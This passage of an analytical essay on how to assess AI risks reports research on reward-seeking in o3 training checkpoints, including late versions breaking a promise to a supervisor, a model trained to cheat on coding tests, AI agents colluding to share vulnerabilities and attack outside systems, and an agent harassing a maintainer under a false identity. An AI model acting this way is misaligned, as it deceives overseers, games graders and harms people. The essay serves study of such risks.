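Population figures are even less useful when the danger lies in a model's goals. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores what a model does and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its users or developers want, or to do whatever it predicts will score highly. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader gives high scores to what people want.

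In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model is following its grader or its users. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3, an older model, from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and in a second set these preferences were swapped. If a model's coding style changed to match the grader's supposed preference, the model was following the grader.

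On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents instead put users in conflict with OpenAI's leadership, or either of them in conflict with EU law, behaviour changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everybody.

Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

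| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was therefore very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it had learned about its grader.

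This evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training a model on invented documents might also change it in ways the researchers didn't intend. To check the method, they tried it on an open model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one measure of coding style, the original model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the model trained to cheat shifted by 86. The researchers would expect this larger shift if the method works.

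No societal indicator would reveal this difference. Before a company released one of these models, wages, skills and opinions would be the same whichever version it had trained. An ordinary product test might also miss the difference, because a model that follows its grader does well when graded. The agent framing helps here because it leads assessors to ask what a system would do if people could no longer check its work.

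Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by how a model's behaviour changes when its information about the grader changes, so the finding doesn't depend on machines having intentions like a person's. Margaryan could deny that o3 is an agent and still accept the result. Breaking a promise about an editing tool is far less serious than taking over a country, but anyone assessing the risk of a sudden takeover needs to know whether good behaviour will last when supervision fails, and the finding is evidence that it might not.

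Other researchers are working on early warnings. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores models on their behaviour and checks whether the score predicts failures in contained scenarios. In some, a model pursues a hidden aim behind compliant answers, and in others, several systems cooperate to get around restrictions. The scenarios are a substitute for real losses of control, which nobody can safely allow just to test the score. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a warning method from intelligence agencies. It separates behaviour that would in theory signal a loss of control from documented cases of that behaviour.

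The environment framing is still useful for assessing takeover. If Crawley and Tanaka are right that agents can become more dangerous in larger numbers, testing one agent thoroughly wouldn't show what 10,000 could do. Crawley and Tanaka propose gradually increasing the number of agents in controlled conditions and measuring how success rates change.

### Does the environment framing excuse people?

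Leo Marx thought the word "technology" let people avoid responsibility, and "environment" can be criticized for the same reason. Whether that criticism is fair depends partly on whether somebody caused the harm and could have prevented it.

In a case that OpenAI reported on in August 2026, AI agents created a message board on the company's internal systems. According to Crawley and Tanaka, the agents used the board to share software vulnerabilities and coordinate unauthorised attacks on other organisations' systems. An ecological model may help explain how the agents became more capable together, but describing the incident only as a problem of agent populations would understate the responsibility of OpenAI, which was running the agents on its own infrastructure.

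The tailored cover letter is different. It would have lost much of its value even if every developer had behaved well, so looking for someone to blame would achieve little.

Somebody can still be responsible for improving matters. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a paper about power in AI testing, uses the political theorist Maeve McKeown's idea of avoidable structural injustice, in which powerful agents could change an unjust structure but don't. McKeown argues that they are morally responsible for changing it. The reasoning applies to harmful conditions more generally, whether or not a less useful cover letter counts as an injustice. Freelancer.com can limit applications and an applicant can't, so the platform has more responsibility for fixing the problem, even if it isn't to blame for it.

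Sometimes somebody is to blame but nobody can find them. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent built with the open-source program OpenClaw attacked a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The agent used an invented human identity, and its operator could not be identified. Nguyen and colleagues drew up 20 questions about conditions that prevent accountability, and found 17 of those conditions in OpenClaw. They conclude that in such cases, trying harder to hold somebody accountable won't work unless the arrangement changes. One such change would be to require every agent to carry a traceable owner's identity.

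Nguyen and colleagues also describe organisations that protect themselves by presenting AI as objective and independent of human influence. The environment framing could help them do this, so the criticism of it is partly right. But the framing isn't the only reason responsibility is hard to assign. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. An assessor who describes a harm as environmental should therefore also name whoever has the power to reduce it.

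### Attributing slow changes to AI

It is harder to say who should act if nobody knows whether AI caused the problem. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harm can build up through everyday use without any single event clearly breaking a rule. This is plausible, but the paper presents its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence that the harm is occurring.

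Suppose loneliness rose by 10% in the five years after chatbots became popular. Comparing users with non-users could understate AI's effect, because people who never use a chatbot may still see less of friends who prefer talking to one. Comparing the country before and after would also capture the effects of other changes, such as rents and working from home, so a researcher couldn't tell from either comparison how much of the rise was due to AI.

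Climate scientists face a similar problem because they have only one Earth. They solve it partly by looking for a distinctive pattern. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter sun would tend to warm both. The Freelancer.com study also found a pattern that a recession wouldn't obviously produce. Soon after the button arrived, tailoring became less informative and employers relied more on reputation scores.

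Researchers can therefore attribute some effects to AI without an unaffected comparison group if they predict a specific pattern and know roughly when it should begin. The method is weaker for societies than for the atmosphere, because no theory of loneliness is as reliable as the physics of heat. It would give little support to a claim as broad as "AI has weakened society".

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people may never feel AI's influence on culture as a loss, because culture shapes the preferences by which they would judge it. If so, asking people whether they are satisfied won't reveal the harm. But a lack of complaints isn't evidence of harm, since people also don't complain when nothing is wrong.

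If researchers recorded people's preferences now and again in ten years, a large change wouldn't by itself show that anything bad had happened. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who approved of marriage between Black and White people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021, and hardly anyone thinks that change was bad. To show that AI had captured a culture, researchers would need evidence about how it changed people's minds, and perhaps about whether those people would object if they knew how.

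### Benefits that go uncounted

The environment framing can also lead people to overlook benefits. Hilf compares AI spreading through offices with an invasive species, and the loss of human judgement with the loss of sea otters, which allowed sea urchins to destroy kelp forests. These comparisons make the situation before AI sound healthy. But when tailored cover letters mattered more, hiring favoured people who had a free evening and wrote fluent English, so a good programmer who writes English badly might be better off now.

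The choice of indicator can have the same effect. In the earlier example of relative disempowerment, an index of household influence would show only a decline, even though people were consuming twice as much. An assessor needs measures of both influence and consumption, because people might accept some loss of influence in return for being much richer.

Benefits to users can disappear from population statistics for the same reason that individual harms do. A program that saves one person an hour of paperwork a week makes no visible difference to national output. Benefits to non-users are also easy to miss. In the Danish colonoscopy trial, AI helped patients who may never have used it themselves. The definition of the environment framing doesn't exclude such effects, but someone searching for hidden harm has little reason to count them.

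The table gives a judgement about which framing is most likely to lead an assessor to each risk, and what she could measure.

| Risk | Most useful framing | What to measure | Main gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen | Tool | What randomly assigned people can make with AI and without it | Help for experts, and newer models |
| Faulty medical advice | Tool | Errors on cases with a known diagnosis, then patients' health | Rare conditions missing from the tests |
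| Sudden takeover | Agent, with environment for large groups | Whether behaviour changes when supervision seems to change, and how agents' success at spreading grows with their number | Models that recognise the test |
| Shared errors | Environment | Share of qualified test applicants whom every screening system rejects | Knowing who is qualified |
| Loss of skill | Tool for each user, environment for a whole profession | Performance without AI over time, and how many people can still do the work | Other causes of decline |
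| Gradual disempowerment | Environment | Labour's share of income, governments' reliance on taxes from workers, and whether organisations can take back decisions they have delegated | Separating AI's effect from other causes, and proving that a loss is permanent |
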